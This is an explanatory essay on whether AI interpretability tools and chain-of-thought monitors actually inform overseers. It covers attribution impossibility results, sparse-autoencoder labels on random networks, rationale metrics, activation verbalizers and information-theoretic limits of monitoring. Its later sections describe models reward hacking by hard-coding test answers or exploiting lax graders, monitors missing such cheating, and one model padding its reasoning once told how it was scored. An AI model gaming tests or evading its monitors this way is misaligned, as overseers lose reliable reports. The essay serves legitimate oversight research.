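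But in that case the auditor's prediction depends on the 95% as much as on the gradient, and somebody has to justify that figure. Günther and colleagues conclude that a developer who offers such explanations must also assert that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. This seems right, and it gives an overseer something to check, such as a limit on tree depth. The demand is also realistic in some settings. The paper cites accurate image classifiers that other researchers have built with low curvature, meaning that their slopes change slowly.

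The definition is also stricter than an overseer usually needs. An anchor with 97% precision establishes that a randomly chosen applicant covered by the rule has a 97% chance of the same decision, which is useful to know. It counts as uninformative on deep trees because Rademacher complexity is calculated by drawing the applicants first and then finding the best-matching function, so there is always a tree whose exceptions fall on those applicants. A real model, however, is fixed before they apply. Still, an auditor looking for discrimination has reason to care about the worst case, because if 3% of the covered applicants live in one postcode, the anchor is consistent with a model that refuses all of them.

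An explanation can also meet the definition of informative and still be of little use. If ten features each have ten possible levels, a model can assign a separate score to each of the ten billion combinations. SHAP counts as informative here, but it supplies only ten equations about those ten billion scores, and the proof that complexity drops covers only samples of at least 9,999,999,999 applicants. The paper acknowledges that its framework doesn't yet measure how much information an explanation carries.

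*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) starts from specific questions about a model, which is closer to an overseer's position. It considers attribution methods, such as SHAP, that are complete (the scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline) and linear (the attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions). The paper proves that for moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves, including whether it relies on a spurious feature. It also finds that once the question is clear, running the model many times can outperform complex attribution methods. The loan auditor could change the postcode on a set of applications while keeping income and regional costs fixed, and count the extra refusals.

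These results are relevant to Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which gives people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current tools for explaining single decisions are appropriate for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses, including under the Act. On that view, SHAP values would need additional information, such as a guarantee of simplicity, to be suitable for these uses. However, their theorems don't settle what the law requires. A company could describe the system's role in a decision without using any of these tools, and Article 86 doesn't require an explanation to reveal how the model treats other people.

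### Randomising the model

Researchers can also run the counterfactual test as an experiment, by changing the model and checking whether the explanation changes too. The best-known early example is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues. A saliency map is a heatmap of the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. The researchers replaced the learned weights of trained classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the layer nearest the output. Some kinds of map, including plain gradients, changed substantially. Others, such as guided backpropagation, barely changed when the layers nearest the output were random, even though the network could no longer classify anything. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that picks out outlines and needs no trained model.

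In a 2019 paper, Cynthia Rudin urged people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones. She showed a photograph of a husky with two saliency maps, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that looked almost the same. Such a map may correctly show which parts of the image the network is using, but it doesn't explain why the network classified the image as a husky rather than a flute.

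Replacing every weight is a crude change, so failing this check is much more informative than passing it. If a tool produces the same map for a trained and a random network, the map can't show what the network learned in training. But a tool that passes could still give the same explanation for a good loan model and a bad one, because both are trained and differ only in how they use postcodes.

### Feature labels for networks that have learned nothing

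The same question arises with sparse autoencoders for language models. They often produce tens of thousands of features, far too many to label by hand, so researchers have a language model write the labels and the same model or another grade them. In a grading method called fuzzing, the grader sees a label and some passages with words marked, and judges whether the marked words fit the label. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

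Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they compared the trained model with three random versions:

- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar scale;
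- the same, but keeping the learned embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each word or word fragment (token) at the input and output.

In a control, the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token, so the same word never produced the same input twice. Separate autoencoders were trained on each version, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote and graded the labels for 100 features sampled from each autoencoder.

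For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to guessing. The trained and random scores were further apart for the smallest models. Training the autoencoders on ten times as much text gave similar results for the two model sizes tested.

The labels for the random networks could be accurate. One feature of an untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model had a label about the word "papers", and it did respond to that word, whether the text concerned abrasive papers, students' essays or a driver's documents. A random network still represents each word differently from the others, and an autoencoder can pick that up. But the label would fit practically any network that reads text, so it doesn't help an overseer find out what a particular network has learned.

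Heap and colleagues did find a way to distinguish trained models from random ones, by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, and some features responded to many different words that all fitted one label. Features of the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every layer. Sparse autoencoders can therefore find more in a trained model than in a random one, but the average label score doesn't show it.

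Researchers can also randomise the autoencoder instead of the language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze parts of their autoencoders at random values during training, then tested how well the five most useful features could detect a given concept. The partly random autoencoders came within 3% to 8% of fully trained ones. Good performance on this test is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts. The result doesn't mean that the features were empty, since the underlying language model had learned normally.

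### Scores that change when the model doesn't

A generic explanation stays the same when the model changes, but a label's score can have the opposite problem and change when the model and the feature are the same. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much label scores depend on choices that have nothing to do with the feature. They used Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and aimed for about 250 features in each experiment. They varied the collection of texts, the random draw of ten example texts from the 100 that activate a feature most strongly, the language model that writes the label, and the wording of the label.

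The labels were scored in four ways: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. In simulation, a language model uses the label to predict how strongly the feature will respond, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real responses. In detection, the model uses the label to pick out the texts that activate the feature. Purity measures whether the texts that activate the feature most strongly are the ones that express the labelled concept.

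The table shows the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value near 1 means features keep their scores when the choice changes, and a value near 0 means they don't. Each cell gives Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of example texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
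| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Model writing the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Some of the variation between collections is legitimate, because a feature that responds to computer code will behave differently on Wikipedia. Variation between draws of examples can't be justified this way. For one Pythia feature, five draws produced almost identical labels, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Across all the Pythia features, the average simulation score was 0.52 on one draw and −0.12 on another. When features were ranked by simulation, detection or purity score, the top ten on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as expected by chance, or less.

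The design of the autoencoder made little difference by comparison, although researchers often use these scores to decide which design is better. In the paper's detailed breakdown, the draw accounts for 50% of the variation in Pythia's simulation scores and the design for 2%, while the main text gives 59% and less than 7%. The design's highest share in the breakdown is 15%, for detection on Apertus. The study used one grader and one layer of each model, so other set-ups might be more stable.

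Fuzzing, the main measure that Heap and colleagues used, did badly here, but noise in the measure is unlikely to fully explain why their trained and random networks looked alike. Their noise control scored clearly lower on fuzzing, and they found a similar overlap between trained and random networks when they used detection instead.

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation on several draws and treating an intraclass correlation below 0.5 as a warning. This would catch scores that depend on luck, but an untrained network could get high scores on every draw. An overseer who wants to rely on feature labels therefore also needs the comparison with a random network.

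## Too predictable: explanations that repeat what the overseer already knew

Suppose the loan auditor changes only the postcode on a set of applications and finds that postcode raises the model's refusals. Later, an explanation tool reports statement P about the same model: "postcode raised refusals with income and regional costs held fixed". P is true, it has the right level of detail for the release decision, and the tool would never have reported it for a good model. But the auditor already knew it from the test. A colleague who hadn't heard about the test would learn from the same report that the model is bad.

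An explanation is predictable for an overseer if

I(M; E | K) = 0,

where M is the model, E is the explanation and K is everything the overseer already knows. If this is zero, the explanation adds nothing about any question one could ask about the model, including whether it is bad. On average, P removes 0.469 bits of uncertainty for the colleague and none for the auditor. So nobody can tell whether an explanation is predictable without finding out who will read it and what they already know.

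Earlier evidence often settles less than this, and it can make most of a tool's reports predictable while making the rest more informative. Suppose the auditor has time only for a quick version of the postcode test, which flags every bad model but also 10% of the good ones. Of 100 models, it flags 10 bad ones and 9 good ones. For the 81 models it clears, the auditor can predict the tool's report on P. For the 19 it flags, the chance of a bad model is 53%, which leaves the auditor with almost a full bit of uncertainty, all of which P removes. Averaged over all 100 models, P gives this auditor 0.19 bits, less than half of what it gives the colleague. For a flagged model, it gives the auditor more than twice what the colleague gets.

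### The silence of a smoke alarm

A household expects its smoke alarm to stay silent tonight. If there is a fire on one night in 1,000 and the alarm always detects it, silence carries only log₂(1/0.999) = 0.0014 bits of surprise. The alarm is still useful because it would sound if there were a fire, so its silence means there isn't one. The household learns nothing from the silence of an alarm with a dead battery, because that alarm would be silent during a fire too.

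Mutual information distinguishes the two alarms because it averages over every message each could produce. The average is 0.001 × 9.97 + 0.999 × 0.0014 = 0.011 bits for the working alarm and zero for the dead one. The working alarm's figure is small because fires are rare, which leaves little uncertainty to remove. It doesn't measure what the household would lose by sleeping through a fire.

The same applies to a monitor that reads an AI agent's transcripts and reports "no sign of sabotage" for 999 out of every 1,000. A reviewer can predict nearly all of these reports, but that is a poor reason to switch the monitor off, because it may still detect sabotage when it occurs. A long run of correct reports is weak evidence that it can, since a program that always printed "no sign of sabotage" would have nearly the same record. To find out, someone has to test the monitor on transcripts that contain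 sabotage.

Surprising messages can be just as empty. An alarm that beeped at random would often surprise the household, and would reveal nothing about fires.

Predictability therefore depends on all the explanations an overseer might have received, so an evaluator can't judge it from a single explanation. To measure it, the evaluator could ask overseers to guess each explanation before reading it, for a set of models that includes some with the faults the overseers are worried about. If the overseers also guess correctly for the faulty models, the explanations are predictable to them.

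### Information that a particular reader can use

The definition awkwardly counts any explanation as predictable for an auditor who has a copy of the model's weights, because mutual information is calculated as if the overseer had worked out everything that follows from K.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this problem with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but anyone who can't break the cipher learns almost nothing from them.

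Their solution is to replace the ideal receiver with a set V of prediction rules that a real receiver could use. A rule f takes some side information x, or none, and gives a probability for each possible value of Y. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any rule in V can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[ −log f[x](y) ],

and the usable information, or V-information, is the amount by which X lowers it:

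I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. If X and Y are independent, it is zero for any V. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes it as an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information".

Processing a message can raise its V-information but never its mutual information with anything, and this difference matters a great deal for explanations. Decrypting the opponent's messages raises their V-information, and so does running a tool that takes a loan model's weights and reports whether P holds. The report contains nothing that wasn't already in the weights, but the auditor can use all 0.469 bits from the report and practically none directly from the weights.

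In a 2021 paper, John Hewitt and colleagues added a version that subtracts what the receiver already had:

I_V(E → Y | K) = H_V(Y | K) − H_V(Y | E, K).

This makes the test of predictability more realistic, because the result depends on what the overseer can do with K as well as on what K contains. The same explanation could be predictable for a laboratory that can run thousands of experiments on the model overnight but informative for a small regulator with the same files.

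### REV and the vacuous rationale

*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) uses this formula to score rationales, which are short texts that explain why an answer is right. The score is meant to give no credit for restating the question and the answer. For example, a program combines the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator" into "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator". The paper calls this sentence a vacuous rationale and uses it as the baseline K.

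They then train two language models as evaluators. One, g′, predicts the answer y from the vacuous rationale b alone. The other, g, gets both b and the real rationale r. The score is

REV(x, y, r) = −log g′[b](y) + log g[r, b](y),

where x is the question, which enters through b.

Suppose g′ gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.5. If the rationale is that cold slows decay, and g gives "refrigerator" 0.8, the score is log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 bits. If the rationale only repeats that mushrooms stay fresh in the refrigerator, the probability stays at 0.5 and the score is zero. If the rationale is that mushrooms grow in damp woods, and the probability falls to 0.2, the score is −1.32 bits. The average score over many questions estimates how informative a source of rationales is, while a single score applies to only one rationale.

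REV detected restatements that two older measures, LAS and RQ, missed. LAS and RQ measure how much more often a model answers correctly when it has the rationale. On ECQA, a set of multiple-choice common-sense questions, both gave vacuous rationales quite high scores, while REV gave them low ones. Crowdworkers also judged rationales from four sources on 230 of the questions. REV ranked the sources in the same order as the crowdworkers, while LAS and RQ swapped the bottom two.

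Human-written rationales also scored poorly on REV in e-SNLI, a popular dataset in which people explained why one sentence does or doesn't follow from another. They averaged 0.08, compared with 0.79 for those in ECQA. Most of the e-SNLI rationales follow a template such as "A implies B", which a reader could have filled in without help.

A high REV score doesn't mean that the answer is right or that the facts in the rationale are true. Chen and colleagues applied REV to the chains of thought of GPT-3 and LaMDA. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59%, but LaMDA's average score was slightly higher, at 0.99 compared with 0.92. Both models usually wrote something new in support of whatever answer they gave.

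### When the baseline gives the answer away

REV measures how much a rationale helps someone work out the answer, but the vacuous rationale it uses as a baseline already contains the answer. The method can work for the mushroom question because the evaluators see neither the question nor the list of options, so they have to guess which word in the sentence was the answer. With yes-or-no questions, the vacuous rationale gives the answer away, since "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" can only come from a question whose answer was yes. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the baseline then leaves almost no uncertainty for a good rationale to remove.

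The test used StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, with four kinds of rationale. The two measures use different scales, so only the order of the scores within each column matters.

| Rationale | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts (people can ride horses, Chuck Norris is a person) | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts, followed by "The answer is True" | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| The question and answer restated | −0.005 | 0.043 |
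| "The answer is True" alone | 0.147 | 0.038 |

REV ranked the bare answer first and the useful facts last. RORA, the replacement that Jiang and colleagues propose, compares an evaluator that sees the question and the rationale with one that sees only the question. To stop the rationale from earning credit by leaking the answer, it takes three steps:

1. A very small model learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone. It is too simple to reason, so the words it relies on most are probably leaks.
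2. An editing model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, so that they no longer track the correct one.
3. The main evaluator trains on the original and rewritten rationales together, with a penalty for relying on anything that predicts the answer well in one version but not in another.

RORA ranked rationales by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Flan-T5 in the same order as human judges did, while REV ranked Flan-T5 first, though the judges ranked it last. For individual rationales, RORA's correlation with the judges was 0.36, against 0.05 for REV, but even 0.36 is too weak to rely on for any one rationale. REV did much better on ECQA, where the options change with every question, than on StrategyQA, so its failure on StrategyQA doesn't invalidate its earlier results.

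Neither measure quite fits an overseer's position, because both treat the answer as the unknown. An overseer reviewing a model's output can already see the answer, so no explanation can reduce their uncertainty about what it is. A useful explanation has to reduce uncertainty about something the model's input and output don't reveal, such as how the model reached the answer or whether it would do the same for another applicant. A rationale about horses could score very well for its facts even if the model had simply memorised the question.

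### Does reading activations add anything to reading the input?

Tools that translate activations into sentences are meant to provide this kind of information. A target model processes some text, and a second language model, the verbalizer, receives the target's activations and answers questions about them. The verbalizer might use information that only the activations contain. Or it might recover the input text from the activations and answer from its own general knowledge, in which case the overseer could have just given the text to any similar model.

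*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., ICML 2026) tries to separate the two. It defines privileged information as information that someone can get by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting the model. The paper studies two methods, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). Patchscopes needs no training. It inserts one token's activation into the verbalizer at each layer in turn, which gives about 30 attempts at every question, and is scored as correct if any attempt is correct. LIT trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations and gives it the activations for every token in the input.

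The first experiment used a benchmark from earlier papers on these methods. For example, the target reads a fragment about the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency. Other questions ask for a dish's country of origin, an athlete's sport or position, the company behind a product, or a star's constellation. Li and colleagues added a comparison in which an ordinary copy of the same model got the fragment and the question as text, with no activations. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over the six kinds of question.

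| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

LIT beat the text-only model on some questions, such as those about athletes' positions, but not overall. The Patchscopes figures are unstable. When the researchers reran the Llama test with the computations in a different order, the average rose to 0.49, still below the text-only result.

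The second experiment tested whether a verbalizer could be getting its answers from the input text. The researchers trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the target's activations, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model along with the question. With the activations for every token, the reconstructions were almost word for word, and the answers averaged 0.64 again. With one token's activation, the reconstructions kept only the gist, so that "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". The best of these still gave about 30% correct answers, somewhat below Patchscopes with all its attempts but well above the roughly 10% it got with one attempt.

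Reconstruction could therefore account for all of LIT's score and much of Patchscopes', but this doesn't prove that either method works that way. To test whether they do, the researchers needed questions that nobody could answer from the text.

### People who don't exist

They invented 72 people, gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music, and trained target models on made-up biographies and interviews about them. The target then read only "My name is" and one of the names, and the verbalizer had to supply that person's details. The verbalizer had never seen the biographies, so it could only get the details from the target's activations or guess them from the name.

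There were three versions. In the first, the details suit the names, so Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the second, the researchers shuffled the details among the names, which made him French and a skier. In the third, everything is invented, such as Gravos Brixuna of Veloria, who plays Zephyrball. These are the shares of correct answers about the person's country, with Llama as both target and verbalizer:

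| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details suit the names | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Invented | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When LIT read the activations of the target that had learned the shuffled details, it gave the country that suited the name 94% of the time and the country the target had learned 3% of the time. Without this result, the first row would look like a success for LIT. For the invented people, both methods scored zero on all six details, although the target completed sentences about them correctly 50% to 92% of the time, depending on the detail.

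Patchscopes got 24% of the sports and 27% of the board games right in the shuffled version. An ordinary model given the same number of attempts but no activations got 19% of each right, so most of Patchscopes' score probably came from having many attempts at questions with few plausible answers.

A reverse test used a verbalizer that had learned about a larger set of invented people and a target that had never encountered them. A verbalizer that only reported what was in the activations would score zero. LIT scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the detail, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. An overseer reading those answers would have credited the target with facts it had never learned.

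### What the benchmarks could not have shown

On the currency and constellation questions, a tool that conveyed privileged information and one that only paraphrased the input could get the same score. High scores on such benchmarks are therefore not evidence either way about whether a tool adds anything to K. The results for the invented people are more direct evidence against the two methods, but they cover only models of about 8 billion parameters and mostly factual questions. Li and colleagues say that verbalization may still provide insights.

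Some later tools have done better on the same kind of test. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on a much wider mixture of tasks and rebuilt the shuffled version of the test with 100 people. The details weren't in the input, and the names offered no clue to them. For three open models, the oracles named about 14% of the details correctly, compared with about 5% without the training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, they named 35%. The paper suggests that low scores may be partly due to the target models, which answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions. The facts may therefore not have been firmly present in the activations.

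Others have had less success. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested publicly released oracles on three tasks that can't be solved by recovering the text, and the oracles scored at or near chance on all three. When an oracle had to predict a model's answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written any of the answer, it produced the same few numbers whatever the problem was. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved how oracles are trained but got only marginal gains in capability.

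The oracle study recommends that evaluators always run the verbalizer without activations too, to measure how much of its score comes from what the overseer already has. Another check is to keep the text the same and change the model. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, did this with copies of a model trained to hide different secret words. The explanations named the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%, whereas a paraphrase of the text would have been the same for every copy. For explanations in words, a similar check is to compare a model's explanations of itself with those written by other models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that models' own explanations help predict their behaviour more than explanations by outside models, even stronger ones.

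## Informative about the wrong question

The loan auditor wants to know whether a lender's model uses postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it does. The lender provides an accurate chart of how the model treats income. If loan models treat income in eight equally common ways, the chart removes log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty about the model. But if each of those ways is as common among models that use postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity as among models that don't, the chance is still 10% after the auditor sees the chart.

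An explanation is about the wrong question if it carries information about the model but none about the property that the overseer is checking. With Y for that property, and M, E and K for the model, the explanation and what the overseer already knows,

I(M; E | K) > 0, but I(Y; E | K) = 0.

Unlike a predictable explanation, the income chart is unhelpful only for some questions. It would be very useful to a colleague checking whether the lender turns away people on low incomes.

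By the earlier definition, the chart is also too coarse for the release decision, because each of its eight patterns covers both good and bad models. But as with Willie Sutton's answer to the priest, more detail of the same kind wouldn't help.

Counting bits about the whole model would be even more misleading, because it would rank the less useful explanation higher. The chart carries 3 bits about the model, more than six times the 0.469 bits in a report on whether postcode raised refusals with income and regional costs held fixed, but only the report helps the auditor decide.

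### Two parts of the information in a chain of thought

One way to oversee a language model is to have a second one, the monitor, read its chain of thought and look for signs of misconduct. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work out how much a monitor can gain from doing this. Their analysis has four quantities:

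- X is the prompt, such as a request for a program that has to pass certain tests;
- Z is the reasoning the model writes first;
- O is the output, in this case the program;
- Y is the property the monitor is checking, such as whether the program cheats by storing the expected test answers instead of computing them.

The monitor sees the prompt and the reasoning but not the output. The analysis assumes that Y depends only on the prompt and the output, so that two identical programs written for the same request either both cheat or both don't. It follows that

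I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

The left side measures how much the reasoning reveals about the output to someone who has the prompt. The first term on the right measures how much it reveals about the property, and the last term measures how much it reveals about the rest of the output to someone who already knows whether the property holds.

We can prove this by counting, in two orders, the information that the reasoning carries about Y and O together. Counting Y first gives the right side. Counting O first gives I(O; Z | X) + I(Y; Z | O, X), and the second term is zero because the reasoning can't add anything about Y for someone who has both the prompt and the output.

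Suppose a model solves a programming task with either a loop or a recursive function (one that calls itself). It uses each half the time and cheats 10% of the time in both cases.

| | Honest | Cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | 45% | 5% |
| Recursion | 45% | 5% |

The uncertainty about the program is 1 bit for its structure plus 0.469 bits for whether it cheats. In its reasoning, the model chooses between loops and recursion and never discusses the tests. It always writes the program with the structure it chose. A monitor that reads this reasoning learns the program's structure, so I(O; Z | X) is 1 bit. But the chance of cheating is 10% for either structure, so I(Y; Z | X) is zero. The equation becomes 1 = 0 + 1.

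None of this reasoning is false. The model did choose the structure that way, and a researcher who edited the reasoning to favour loops would see the program change to match. The model might even have needed the reasoning to solve the task. Earlier work had suggested that monitors can rely more on reasoning that a model needs. Anwar and colleagues show that necessity guarantees only that the left side of the equation is above zero, and the first term on the right may not be. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) demonstrates such failures in experiments where monitors had to predict whether a given attribute was among the key factors behind a model's answer.

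### How much a monitor can gain

Let δ be the gain in accuracy from the reasoning, meaning the accuracy of the best possible monitor that sees the prompt and the reasoning, minus that of the best possible monitor that sees only the prompt. Anwar and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)),

with information in nats, a unit equal to 1.44 bits. If the reasoning carries no information about Y, it can't make any monitor more accurate, however capable the monitor is.

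The real gain can be far below the bound. When 10% of programs cheat, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 90% of the time. Reasoning that exposed every cheating program would add only 10 percentage points to its accuracy, although the bound is 81. Now suppose the reasoning contains a suspicious remark in every case of cheating and in two thirds of the honest cases, which makes it exactly as informative as "location mattered" was about the loan models. The bound is then 28 points, but the gain is zero, because the chance of cheating after a suspicious remark is only 14% and "honest" is still the most accurate guess.

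An overseer might still want to inspect the programs that came with a suspicious remark. Accuracy does not capture the benefit of doing so because, unlike the value of information, it counts a missed cheat and a false alarm as equally bad.

Real monitors also fall short of the best possible one. The paper describes a real monitor as doing two things. From the prompt and the reasoning, it forms an expectation q of what the output will be. It then makes a judgement v about whether such an output has the property. If π is the true distribution of outputs and g is the correct judgement, the monitor's accuracy is at most √(2ε) below the best possible, where

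ε ≤ E[KL(π ‖ q)] + E[KL(g ‖ v)].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another and is zero if they match. The first term is the information gap, and the second is the elicitation error.

Suppose the model writes "special-case the two visible inputs" before it hard-codes the answers to two tests. A monitor that can't interpret the phrase can't predict the program, so it has an information gap. Another monitor might predict the program perfectly but make an elicitation error by classifying hard-coded answers as a legitimate way to save time.

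The two errors need different fixes. Developers can reduce the information gap by training the monitor on examples of the model's reasoning and outputs. Using a copy of the model as the monitor removes the gap, because the copy predicts exactly what the model would produce. Reducing elicitation error requires a more capable monitor, more computation for each judgement, or a clearer definition of cheating. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models.

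Neither repair helps if the reasoning contains nothing about Y. An overseer whose monitor has missed some cheating should therefore read the reasoning from those cases before getting a better monitor.

Under the assumption that Y depends only on the prompt and the output, the reasoning adds nothing about Y for an overseer who has the output and can judge it perfectly. It helps only overseers who can't see the output yet or can't easily judge it. Many outputs are hard to judge, since a program can run to thousands of lines, and Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that the property may be easier to read from the reasoning than from the output. Ordinary mutual information ignores this difference in difficulty, but V-information can capture it. Anwar and colleagues also doubt that the analysis applies when the overseer's question is about the model or its computation. For example, if the question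 is whether the model knew it was being tested, the same output could come from a model that knew and one that didn't.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

The decomposition suggests a way to train models whose reasoning is more useful to monitors. To reward I(Y; Z | X) directly, someone has to label which outputs cheat. Anwar and colleagues instead rewarded I(O; Z | X), which needs no labels.

They had the model attempt each task 16 times. For each attempt, they calculated the probability of the output given that attempt's reasoning, and its average probability given the reasoning from each of the 16 attempts. If these are 0.8 and 0.2, the estimated information is log₂(0.8/0.2) = 2 bits. The estimate is zero if the reasoning would have suited any of the outputs equally well.

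The main experiments used models with 7 billion parameters on three tasks that a model could pass without doing what the task intended:

- in Python programming, the model saw two of the three tests, and the third caught programs written only for those two;
- in mathematics, the grader accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer;
- in translating theorems into the formal language Lean, the grader checked only that the result compiled, so a trivial statement would pass.

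The extra reward worked well on the first two tasks. The monitor was about as accurate as with a reference method that used the true labels to reward reasoning that led the monitor to the right verdict. The model gradually stopped cheating at programming and never started cheating at mathematics. In Lean, the extra reward reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it, and the monitor's accuracy held up less well.

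Rewarding a sum when only one of its terms matters should produce mixed results. The reward rises just as much when the model more fully explains a detail that doesn't matter, such as its choice of loops. In comparison runs without the extra reward, mutual information and monitor accuracy had rank correlations of 0.93 during training on programming and 0.87 on mathematics. The correlation was −0.1 in Lean, which the paper suggests is why the reward did less there.

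Reasoning that contained the finished answer would score highly too, but it would add nothing for anyone who had the output. To see whether a model would exploit this, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model, on difficult science questions and told it that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of its reasoning that contained the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, though a language-model judge classed only 0.9% of cases as deliberate gaming.

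### Legibility and coverage

Mutual information is hard to estimate outside a training run, so developers need a measure that is easier to track. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use a language model to grade each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether the user could read and follow the reasoning, which has to be in the language of the prompt. Coverage is whether the reasoning contains all the steps that someone with the user's expertise would need to reach the same output.

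The grading covers only difficult problems that the model solved. The model may not need its written reasoning on an easy problem, and its reasoning on a failed problem may be poor because it couldn't work out the answer. If it solved a hard problem, it must have done the necessary reasoning somewhere, and the grader checks whether that reasoning is written down.

To test the grader, the researchers damaged good chains of thought. Legibility scores fell sharply when they encoded the text or rewrote it in a fictional language. Coverage scores fell when they deleted important steps, while legibility often stayed high. They then graded five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on hard science, mathematics and puzzle questions. Average scores were 97–100% for legibility and 95–99% for coverage. Some of GPT-OSS-120B's answers lost marks because its reasoning never mentioned the final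 solution.

These scores are about the output O, so they offer little reassurance to an overseer who cares about a property Y. Reasoning can get full marks for legibility while being uninformative about the output. Truly complete coverage would settle any property of the output, because the reader could reconstruct the output and check. But the coverage measure counts only steps that take some thought, and storing two known answers in a program takes almost none, so a chain of thought could leave that step out and still score 4.

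Anwar and colleagues used the same two measures on the models they had trained. The table gives average coverage out of 4.

| Reward during training | Programming | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Passing the task, and the monitor's approval | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Both of these, and mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Legibility was between 3.9 and 4.0 in all nine cases, so it couldn't have revealed a problem. Coverage was highest with the mutual information reward, as one would hope. But the second row had lower monitor accuracy than the first on all three tasks, and much higher coverage on two of them. A developer choosing between those two versions by coverage would have picked the one whose reasoning was less useful to the monitor.

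Emmons and colleagues describe their measures as a complement to tests with deliberately evasive models and as an early warning that reasoning is becoming unreadable or disappearing from the model's output, and the measures suit that purpose well.

### Testing monitors on known cases

A more direct approach is to choose the property first, collect cases where the evaluator knows whether it holds, and see whether a monitor can detect it from the reasoning. Several groups in 2026 used a set of such tests that Guan and colleagues at OpenAI had introduced. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which ran six of them on 12 models, describes three types:

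- Intervention tests run each question with and without some change to the input, to find out whether the change affects the model's behaviour. The monitor then judges whether the reasoning reflects that influence.
- Process tests check whether the reasoning reveals the steps behind the answer, such as the theorems used in a proof.
- Outcome-property tests check whether the reasoning predicts some property of the final response.

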